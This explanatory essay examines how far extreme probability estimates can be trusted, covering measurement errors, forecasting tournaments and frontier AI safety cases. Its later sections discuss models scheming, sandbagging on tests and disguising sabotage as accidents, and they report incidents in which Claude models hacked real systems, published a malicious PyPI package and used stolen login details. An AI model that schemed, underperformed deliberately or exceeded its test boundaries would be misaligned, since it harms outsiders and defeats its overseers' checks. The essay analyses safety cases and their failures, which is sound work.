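Some of the misses were blunders. One laboratory reported the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352 units, give or take 0.82, when the true value was about 31. But careful scientists also made large errors. In 1996 Germany's national measurement institute published a value for the gravitational constant that was 50 standard deviations from the accepted one, and it took eight years to find the cause, a plausible but mistaken assumption about one piece of equipment. In most fields, measurements made since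 2000 have tails just as heavy, so old data do not explain the errors.

The best results came from six leading national laboratories comparing physical standards such as mass and length. Bailey estimates that even work of this quality will produce about 0.1% of results more than five standard deviations off, a thousand times the rate under a normal distribution. When the same laboratories measured chemicals in samples such as salmon or sediment, their results had tails about as heavy as everyone else's.

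For errors in measurement, Bailey's data support Ord's objection to Karnofsky that a bell curve is the wrong shape.

### Applying the corrections to arguments without data

Shlyakhter's correction can be applied to an argument that depends on a measured quantity staying below some limit. Suppose engineers claim that a structure is safe because its strength exceeds the expected load by five standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, the chance that the load exceeds the strength is about one in 3.5 million. Setting u to 1 raises that chance to about 1%. Shlyakhter recommends estimating u from past errors in the most similar cases, and reporting the original figure too so that others can undo the correction.

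No single correction factor is right for everyone. In Alpert and Raiffa's classic experiment on people's 50% ranges, twice as many true values fell outside the ranges as inside. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) recounts that Alpert and Raiffa still thought it inadequate to tell people to widen their ranges, because the errors varied so much between questions and between individuals.

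An argument that gives only a probability has no standard deviation to widen, and converting the probability into a number of standard deviations doesn't solve the problem. One in a billion corresponds to about six standard deviations on the normal curve, and the correction would turn it into about one in 200. By the same conversion, Bob would have one chance in 200 of winning a lottery with a billion tickets. The correction describes how far measured values tend to be from their estimates, so it doesn't apply to Bob's chance or to a claim that some catastrophe is nearly impossible because no known mechanism could cause it.

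The frequency of large misses is also a poor substitute for the chance that an argument fails. The electron mass accepted in 1961 was 3.3 standard deviations from the 1990 value, yet it was accurate to about one part in 20,000. Its margin of error was too small, but the estimate was still excellent for almost any purpose. A failed abstract argument, by contrast, may provide no information about the event.

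Bailey's results still give a reason to distrust extreme probabilities that nobody has tested. Leading laboratories can calibrate their instruments and compare their answers, yet about one in 1,000 of their results is far outside the stated range. Bailey warns that this rate may be an underestimate, since measurements that agree with one another can all be wrong. It would be surprising if theorists without any such checks could reliably recognise a one-in-a-billion event.

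Looking for possible errors can be worthwhile even if it does not produce a number. *Uncertainty unquantified* (2026) argues this with examples from the history of measuring the speed of light. For the mortgage securities, asking what would happen if house prices fell everywhere at once would have been more useful than multiplying every margin of error by a standard factor.

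## Experiments on extreme confidence and the record of expert forecasts

Physicists can calculate at least part of their margin of error, but people who judge an abstract argument usually have to decide for themselves how sure to be. Psychologists have tested how well people do this by asking them questions with known answers.

In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people 106 pairs of causes of death, such as leukaemia and drowning, and asked them which kills more Americans and what the odds were that their answer was right. Up to odds of about 3 to 1 (75% confidence), the odds matched people's accuracy fairly well, but beyond that confidence rose much faster than accuracy. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. When they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right 85% to 90% of the time.

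The researchers checked whether people had misunderstood large odds. Before repeating the experiment, they gave a 20-minute lecture on odds and probabilities, with a chart for converting one into the other. Answers that people rated at 1,000 to 1 were still wrong about one time in six. In another repeat, 39 of 42 people said they would bet money on the answers they had rated at 50 to 1 or better. When the researchers played such bets for real, 13 of 19 people took part. About 12% of the answers they bet on were wrong, and they would all have lost money if the researchers had not waived the losses.

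Someone who knows nothing about a pair has a 50% chance of choosing correctly. An error rate of 10% therefore suggests that about 20% of the judgments were no better than guesses, whether the person gave odds of ten thousand to one or a million to one.

This does not mean that every million-to-one estimate has a 10% chance of being wrong. At such extreme odds people have no room to err on the side of caution, so any slip or misreading looks like overconfidence. The results also depend on the questions. People are most overconfident on hard questions and tend to be underconfident on very easy ones. In 1991 the psychologist Gigerenzer and two colleagues published a theory of when overconfidence should appear, disappear or reverse. It assumes that people rely on clues that usually work, such as a top football team as a sign that one city is larger than another. Quiz writers like questions on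 which those clues mislead. When the questions instead compared randomly chosen pairs of large German cities, people's average confidence was within a percentage point of their accuracy, compared with about 14 points too high on ordinary general-knowledge questions.

People tend to discuss arguments for extreme conclusions when those conclusions are surprising and the usual clues point the other way. Like the quiz questions, these arguments are not a random sample, so the overconfidence found in quizzes may be more relevant to them than the good calibration found on random questions.

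### Political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. They included journalists, economists, foreign policy specialists and intelligence analysts. He asked them, for example, whether apartheid would end peacefully and whether Quebec would leave Canada. A typical question offered three possible outcomes, such as low, medium or high economic growth, and forecasters rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10, according to a summary of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*.

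The study produced 82,361 forecasts. About 15% of the events that experts said had little or no chance of happening did happen, and about 27% of the events they called "sure things" did not, according to a review of *Superforecasting*, a later book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports that experience, specialty and access to classified information made no difference.

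Some of the supposedly impossible events were only unlikely. On a scale with steps of 10 percentage points, a forecaster who thought an event had a 3% chance would probably have rounded it to zero. But rounding can explain an error rate of at most about 5%, a third of the rate Tetlock found.

The experts' "sure things" may have failed more often (27%) than their "impossible" events happened (15%) because each question had three possible outcomes. Suppose that some of the confident judgments were worthless and the rest were right, and that the three outcomes were equally likely whenever a judgment was worthless. In those cases, an event judged impossible would happen a third of the time, and an event judged certain would fail to happen two-thirds of the time. To produce the observed error rates, about 45% of the judgments of impossibility and 40% of the judgments of certainty would have to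 be worthless. This model is crude, but it shows that the experts need not have been more careless about certainties than about impossibilities.

The study found that experts struggled to beat educated people from other fields, and had trouble beating simple projections from base rates for some kinds of event, such as changes of leader. It did not find that their forecasts were worthless, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, reject the common summary that experts did no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts.

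### When forecasts are too timid

Some forecasters show little or no overconfidence, including expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and US National Weather Service meteorologists, all of whom regularly find out whether they were right. Political experts and people who estimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe seldom get such clear feedback.

Tetlock later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Most questions concerned world events within the next year or so. The project called its most accurate 2% of forecasters **superforecasters**. In their book, Tetlock and Gardner report that the project's combined forecasts beat the tournament's official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that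 selecting superforecasters improved accuracy by 25% to 40%, and that training improved it by 8% to 12%.

The project's researchers also found that the average of many people's forecasts was often too close to 50%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why. If the best forecast is 98%, random errors can lower someone's answer a long way but can raise it by only two points, so they pull the average down. Each forecaster may also know only part of what the group knows, and so be less confident than someone who knew all of it.

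To correct for this, researchers push the average p toward 0 or 1 with the formula

p* = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where a is greater than 1. Suppose three people start at 50% and each sees a different, independent piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 70%. Their average is 70%, but by Bayes' theorem someone who had seen all three pieces would be about 93% confident. Setting a to 3 in the formula gives exactly that result. If all three people had seen the same evidence, 70% would already be right and a should be 1. The right push therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, just as the value of a second argument leg depends on how much it shares with the first.

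The benefit of this kind of correction may also depend on how far ahead people are forecasting. Tetlock and colleagues tested a related method, which starts from the base rate and estimates how much separate information the forecasters have. With enough forecasters, it was more accurate than a simple average for forecasts 5 and 10 years ahead, but slightly less accurate for forecasts 25 years ahead. They suggest that forecasters may disagree at 25 years mainly because of random errors, which averaging removes.

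Discounting everyone's confidence would make good forecasts worse. Suppose a forecaster gives many events a 98% chance, and 98% of them happen. If a reader allows a 10% chance that the forecaster's reasoning is worthless, and would fall back on 50% in that case, each forecast drops to 93.2%. The reader would then expect 6.8% of the events not to happen, more than three times the actual rate of 2%. A common measure of accuracy is the **Brier score**, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better, and the discount would raise the average score on these forecasts by about 12%.

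As with expected reliability, the discount counts the same doubt twice. Readers should discount a stated probability only if they think its author is less reliable than the number implies. For an average of independent forecasts, the right correction may be to make it more extreme.

But forecasting tournaments cannot justify pushing very small probabilities closer to zero. With a = 2, the formula turns an average forecast of 90% into 98.8%, which researchers can test on a few hundred questions. It also turns one in 1,000 into about one in a million, and no tournament has had nearly enough questions to test that.

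### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock co-founded, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, asking forecasters about catastrophes over the rest of the century. According to FRI, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. In the fourth and last stage, each team could also read another team's forecasts and reasons. FRI offered rewards for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy.

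The table gives each group's median estimates for 2100, most of them from FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. Domain experts are those who specialised in the risk in question.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
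| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI was about eight times the superforecasters', and months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' theorem requires, but less puzzling if they were looking for support for what they already believed, with little risk of soon being embarrassed by a wrong forecast.

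The experts who did not drop out may also have been more worried about extinction than other specialists in their fields. Commenters on FRI's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts, but 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about human extinction is common.

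Estimates of small probabilities can also depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. In a separate survey of the public, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when FRI asked for odds ("1 in X") instead of percentages. The risk was the same in both versions, so at least one of the typical answers must have been wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among tournament participants because they had more settled views or more practice with probabilities. The employee added that researchers had hardly studied how to forecast low probabilities. Asking superforecasters and experts the same questions in both formats would show how much the format affects their answers.

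FRI later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. According to FRI, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The arithmetic mean of these estimates is about 10%, almost all of which comes from the concerned group's estimate. The geometric mean is about 1.5%. The choice of average changes the result by a factor of more than six, and these forecasters have no record on such questions to show which average works better.

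### The questions that have resolved

By September 2025, FRI could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probabilities both groups gave to what happened on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

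| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a probability of about one in 32,000 that all of them would happen. But the same rapid improvement in AI models produced all four, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Anyone who misjudged that trend would do badly on all of them. The results are a reason to distrust these superforecasters' views on the speed of AI progress, but only weak evidence that they are overconfident in general.

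Forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, where they expected too much progress. The superforecasters' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.6 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The experts' better results on AI could therefore partly reflect a general tendency to expect fast progress in their own fields.

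Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters failed to beat simply assuming that nothing changes or extending the current trend. FRI explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. It may have beaten the assumption that nothing changes, but it did not beat extending the trend.

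### Forecasts of recent AI progress

More recent forecasts have also mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a forecaster would have done well by expecting those leaders' six-month predictions to come true within six to 18 months.

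Todd, a writer who has argued that AI could match human abilities by 2030, was more optimistic about progress than most forecasters. In August 2025 he joined an FRI forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd had not expected a score that high until about 2030.

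The progress on unsolved problems surprised forecasters even more. In December 2024 a survey asked over 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve a problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The median answer was about 2054. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, but in October 2026 he reported that it seemed to have solved one of the seven that September. The AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, came in November.

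Todd traces many of his errors to caution. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would continue or slow to its earlier pace, so he often forecast about halfway between the two trends. Karnofsky recommended this kind of shrinkage toward a prior for charity estimates, but here it made the forecasts worse. It may still have been a reasonable policy, since a forecaster who always expects a recent acceleration to continue will sometimes be badly wrong. Todd also notes that on a curve of this kind, a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expected equal steps in percentage points would predict too little.

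Some forecasts were accurate or too fast. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on total economic output or employment by now. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a review of their own scenario, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

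Other forecasts were close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%. The actual score was 40.7%. The same respondents underestimated the score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 percentage points. A 2016 survey asked 352 AI scientists about 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their forecasts about six years later and judged them "just right" overall.

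Most of the errors of the past two years underestimated AI, but they all concern a single technology during a period of fast progress, so they do not show that forecasters will always underestimate it. They do show that doubting a forecast is different from moving it toward "no change". A critic who lowered Todd's 32% because it seemed too bold would have made the error larger.

Someone who underestimated AI's mathematical ability should expect powerful systems sooner, but the chance that such systems cause a catastrophe depends on further questions that no benchmark has tested.

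### Whether a good record carries over to rare events

Agreement among accurate short-range forecasters about distant risks would be useful evidence, but there was little sign of it in the persuasion tournament. When FRI compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, the correlations were all close to zero. The most and least accurate quarters of participants did not hold clearly different views about extinction. However, only 38 questions had resolved, many of them easy, so FRI may have measured skill too imprecisely to find a modest connection.

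FRI also measured how well people predicted what other participants would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. This result is hard to interpret, because someone can predict other forecasters' answers well and still share their mistakes.

Longer-range forecasts provide some direct evidence. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that a few dozen people had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasts covered which countries would openly become nuclear powers and which would break apart or change their borders. Specialists in nuclear proliferation were wrong 23% of the time when they gave a country more than a 50% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power, and 2% of the time when they gave it less than 50%. The corresponding figures for other participants were 45% and 4%.

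Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage over other participants. The proliferation result is encouraging because it covers up to 25 years and participants spent only about a minute on each country. But the researchers chose slow-moving subjects and plausible candidates, and only three countries became declared nuclear powers.

The participants in 1997 also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation specialists put it at 5% over 10 years, and the others put it at 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists got better scores. If a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, their average Brier score would have been 0.85, against 0.73 for the others. That one event would have reversed the ranking, and Tetlock and colleagues point out that this will happen whenever an unexpected disaster strikes that the best forecasters had considered less likely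 than everyone else did.

The absence of a nuclear war also leaves the actual risk very uncertain. Even if the annual chance had been 5%, the world would have had a 28% chance of getting through 25 years without one.

Extinction forecasts are harder still to score, because extinction would leave nobody to score them and survival is only weak evidence about which forecast was right. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% is the right probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100. If humanity survives until then, the probability that the superforecasters were right rises only from 50% to 50.7%. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes ordinary forecasting tournaments as poorly suited to this subject because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies for the distant outcomes are hard to find.

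Ordinary scoring also gives forecasters little reason to get small probabilities right. If an event has a 1% chance, a forecaster who says 1% will get an average Brier score of 0.0099, and one who says it is impossible will get 0.01, a difference that hardly any tournament could detect. For catastrophes, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a **logarithmic score**, which penalises forecasters by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Calling an event impossible therefore brings an infinite penalty if it occurs. This encourages forecasters to take small risks seriously, but researchers still need many rare events before they can tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.

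AI may make such tests easier. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents now match skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, FRI's standard test. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. It says the next task is to learn how quickly their performance declines on other kinds of questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

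An AI system could forecast thousands of unlikely events for less money than any team of superforecasters would need. If it gave 1,000 independent events a one in 1,000 chance each, about one should happen. If ten happened, the forecasts would probably be about ten times too low. Such a test could show whether a forecaster's small probabilities are reliable for events with base rates, such as bankruptcies, coups or earthquakes. An unprecedented catastrophe has no base rate, so a forecaster who did very well on the test might still rely on a flawed argument when estimating the probability of one.

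## How much confidence an AI safety case can support

Forecasts about AI and human extinction mostly concern systems that do not exist yet. A company deciding whether to release a particular model faces a narrower question, and it can test the model first. Some AI companies have begun to answer this question with safety cases, the structured arguments that engineers use for nuclear plants and aircraft. A safety case supports its conclusion only if the argument is sound, so confidence in it needs the same discount as confidence in a physicist's report on the safety of a collider.

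### The parts of a case

A safety case divides one broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. One template for the risk that criminals will use a model for hacking begins with the claim "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". It divides this into two narrower claims: that the model would not make attackers more effective at conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. The supporting evidence might include tests in which the model tries to break into a practice network and fails.

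This is an **inability argument**. If the model cannot do the harm, it does not matter who asks it to or whether its safeguards work. Other safety cases accept that the model could do the harm, but argue that safeguards would stop it or that the model can be trusted not to.

A **defeater** is a specific reason why a claim or a step in the argument might be false. For example, a model may have failed a hacking test because the testers gave it poor instructions or weak tools, or because it recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. The steps between claims have defeaters too, since some attacks may fit neither of the template's categories, conventional and new. Developers can answer a defeater with evidence, change the system, weaken the claim, or leave the defeater unresolved and tell the decision-maker.

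### Seven components at 99.3%

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) used the Assurance 2.0 method to try to quantify confidence in the cyber template. They separate the probability stated in a claim from confidence in the argument for it. For example, a weather forecaster whose predictions of sunny days have come true 19 times out of 20 can be 95% confident in the next one. A developer can therefore make a strong claim, such as "this model poses no cyber risk", and accept low confidence in it. Or it can claim only that the chance of damage above some amount is below some percentage, and be more confident.

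They write the probability that the system is safe as a function of these two numbers but do not specify the function. The basic formula is one such function, but it needs a third number, the fallback. They define zero confidence to mean that the argument gives the claim no support. The system might still be safe in that case, and the fallback is the probability that it is, which has to be estimated without relying on the argument.

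They then took a small fragment of the case, with just seven components, and asked how sure someone must be of each to have 95% confidence in the whole. If the doubts add up, the doubt about each component can be at most 5%/7, or 0.7%. If the components are independent and their probabilities multiply, the confidence in each must be at least the seventh root of 0.95. Both methods require 99.3% confidence in each component. A full case would be much larger, and with 70 components the first method would require 99.93% for each.

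Barrett, Fox and colleagues doubted that anyone could reach even 99.3% confidence, especially in components that depend on future events, such as what attackers will do with the model. Their result assumes that every component is necessary, and they note that several different arguments for the same claim might ease the requirement. That would help only to the extent that the arguments fail independently, as with the argument legs at Sizewell B.

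A figure like 99.3% also has no clear source. Standards for car electronics and aircraft software set how much rigour a given level of risk demands, but no such standard exists for the most advanced AI. Developers can ask experts, but outsiders cannot easily reproduce an expert's judgment. Barrett, Fox and colleagues therefore tried a panel of language models. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts typically give separate estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise. Others can rerun the panel and read how it reached its numbers.

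A panel can also reproduce the same mistake every time. Language models learn from much the same text, so five that agree may provide little more evidence than one. Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend investigating the method further, and conclude that quantifying confidence is hard but that trying can improve the safety case. Someone choosing between 97% and 99% for a component has to think about what could be wrong with it.

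### An outside review of DeepMind's case

In a 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by **scheming**, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, such as how people oversee it. It judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these, based on the model's performance on simpler tasks meant to stand in for real scheming.

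The second half has some protection against error, because the model only has to lack one of the two abilities. But the first half has no such protection; if a model can cause severe harm without great stealth, its poor performance on stealth tests is no longer reassuring.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the case was clearer and more open about its own weaknesses than most public justifications for releasing a model. But the six reviewers, who spent about a day a week on it for three months, found reasons to doubt the first half of the case in business history. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four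 million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both incidents required only access to an important system and a failure of the usual checks, not stealth.

CrowdStrike is a better counterexample than Knight Capital, whose loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm. The reviewers had to define severe harm themselves because the safety case did not. Both events were accidents, whereas the case concerns deliberate harm. But a scheming model could make the same kind of change and let people assume it was a mistake, which would take much less skill than a long covert campaign. DeepMind's support for the opposite view was a short comparison with human employees, whom oversight has usually stopped from sabotaging their companies.

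The second half also had problems, which some of the same researchers listed in a later paper. The tests of stealth and of situational awareness used the same general method, so one flaw in it could undermine both. The human scores used for comparison were noisy, and the comparison gave the opposite result on two of five tasks. A model aware enough to recognise a test could also have changed its behaviour. The researchers judged that the tests only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked these abilities in real use.

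The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide anything. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind supplied no analysis of how critical the system was. Engineers use such an analysis to decide how much rigour a case requires, and without one a reader cannot judge how much confidence would be enough or whether the case provides it.

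An inability argument also stops holding once the model gains the abilities it lacked. The reviewers point out that awareness of its situation makes a model more useful, so developers are working to increase one of those abilities. The reviewers wanted the safety case to specify what behaviour would show that it no longer held.

All of this makes the argument more likely to fail, but it isn't evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. It also doesn't show how likely severe harm would be if the argument failed.

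### A target of one in 10,000

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried to use DeepMind's safety case as part of a larger one in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, published in August 2026. They invented a company, RobotCorp, that wants a coding agent built on Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots that work alongside people. The larger case's main claim is that the chance of the agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is below one in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products.

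The researchers divide this allowance equally between harm involving human malice and harm without it, at one in 20,000 each. They then split the second share equally between mistakes and scheming, at one in 40,000 each. The halving makes the numbers add up, but the case contains no reason to think that mistakes and scheming are equally likely. In the draft, the researchers allot the full one in 40,000 to harm from scheming through the robots' software, which leaves nothing for harm the agent does directly to RobotCorp's own systems. They note that they had not yet set the allocations at that level.

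The researchers' table of 18 defeaters has an entry for the main claim: "No derivation of the numeric target and no confidence assessment". They left it open and rated it moderately severe. Nobody relied on the number, because RobotCorp is fictional and the researchers decided that the draft could support only a decision to fund more work. A real company would still have to explain why a one in 10,000 chance of a death or large loss every three months is low enough. If a thousand companies each accepted that risk, they should expect one such event about every two and a half years.

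Suppose RobotCorp completed the safety case and an independent reviewer gave its argument a 10% chance of failing. Even if harm were impossible when the argument held, the overall probability of harm would be 10% of the fallback, which is the probability of harm if the argument fails. To keep the overall probability below one in 10,000, the fallback would have to be below one in 1,000. If a risk of one in 20,000 remained even when the argument held, the fallback would have to be below about one in 1,800.

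| Chance that the argument fails | Highest fallback probability for a one-in-10,000 claim, if a sound argument leaves no risk |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 500 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 |
| 0.01% | Any |

The last row is the worst-case bound, which requires 99.99% confidence in the argument. The 5% row matches the 95% confidence that Barrett, Fox and colleagues thought would be very hard to reach for seven components.

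### What could justify a low fallback

A record of safe use is the most obvious support. To be 95% confident that the risk is below one in 1,000 per three-month period, a statistician would want about 3,000 such periods without harm. A thousand companies using the same model could supply them in nine months, but they could all share the same hidden fault, and harm from defective robot software may take years to appear. The record may also come from earlier models that lacked the dangerous ability, while the fallback concerns a model that may have it.

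Another possible justification is that ability alone does not cause harm. The model would also have to attempt the harm, find an opportunity and succeed. Giving each of these a 10% chance produces one in 1,000. The same kind of multiplication went wrong in forecasting Donald Trump's nomination, and it is unreliable here because all three chances depend on why the argument failed. If the testers gave the model poor tools, an attempt may be no more likely than before. If the model deliberately hid its ability, both an attempt and success are much more likely. Even a small chance of deliberate concealment could therefore account for most of the fallback probability.

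Physical limits are more convincing because they do not depend on the model's abilities or aims. For example, a robot's motors can be too weak to injure anyone, whatever its software does. Few uses of a general-purpose model have such simple limits.

Evidence from outside a safety case can also keep the risk estimate low even if the case's argument fails. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument and found it inadequate. The argument relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, which METR criticised for its small sample and its wording. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. But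 by the time of the review, METR had tested the model itself, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field. METR therefore agreed that the risk was very low.

So one reviewer judged a real safety argument inadequate but still accepted its conclusion because of outside evidence. That evidence had accumulated since the model's release, and a company deciding whether to release a model does not yet have such evidence.

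### Tests that had internet access

Anyone who relies on test results has to assume that the testers set up the tests as intended. Anthropic had an outside partner build exercises in which its Claude models had to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a secret. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) analyses four incidents in which the models broke into real systems. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

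Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, disclosed three incidents. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found a fourth incident in August while collecting transcripts for METR. It dated from January, so the internet access had gone unnoticed for at least six months. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

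Anthropic's explanation changed too. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models apparently attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It also acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

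The first three incidents involved six test runs, or about one in 23,500 of the transcripts in the first search. But all four incidents came from one partner's exercises, so the runs were not independent trials of whether the tests were sealed. Treating them as independent could make an analyst too confident that isolation almost never fails. Estimating how often it fails would require counting test set-ups, which are far fewer than runs.

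An open internet connection hardly weakens a claim that a model lacks some ability, since internet access would normally help the model succeed, but it refutes a claim that the company can test dangerous abilities without risk to outsiders. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. That incident is evidence about Claude Mythos 5's behaviour but not about failed isolation, because the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

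Companies publish such assumptions when they fail, and nobody has counted the ones that held, so the incidents do not provide a failure rate for safety cases. They still make it hard to defend 99.9% confidence in an assumption when the only reason for that confidence is that everyone involved believed it.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Another disputed assumption concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its safety policy sets a threshold for this. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold when progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

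The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

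METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public wording had made the acceleration sound smaller, and Anthropic more certain of it, than the private figures justified. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Cotra. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

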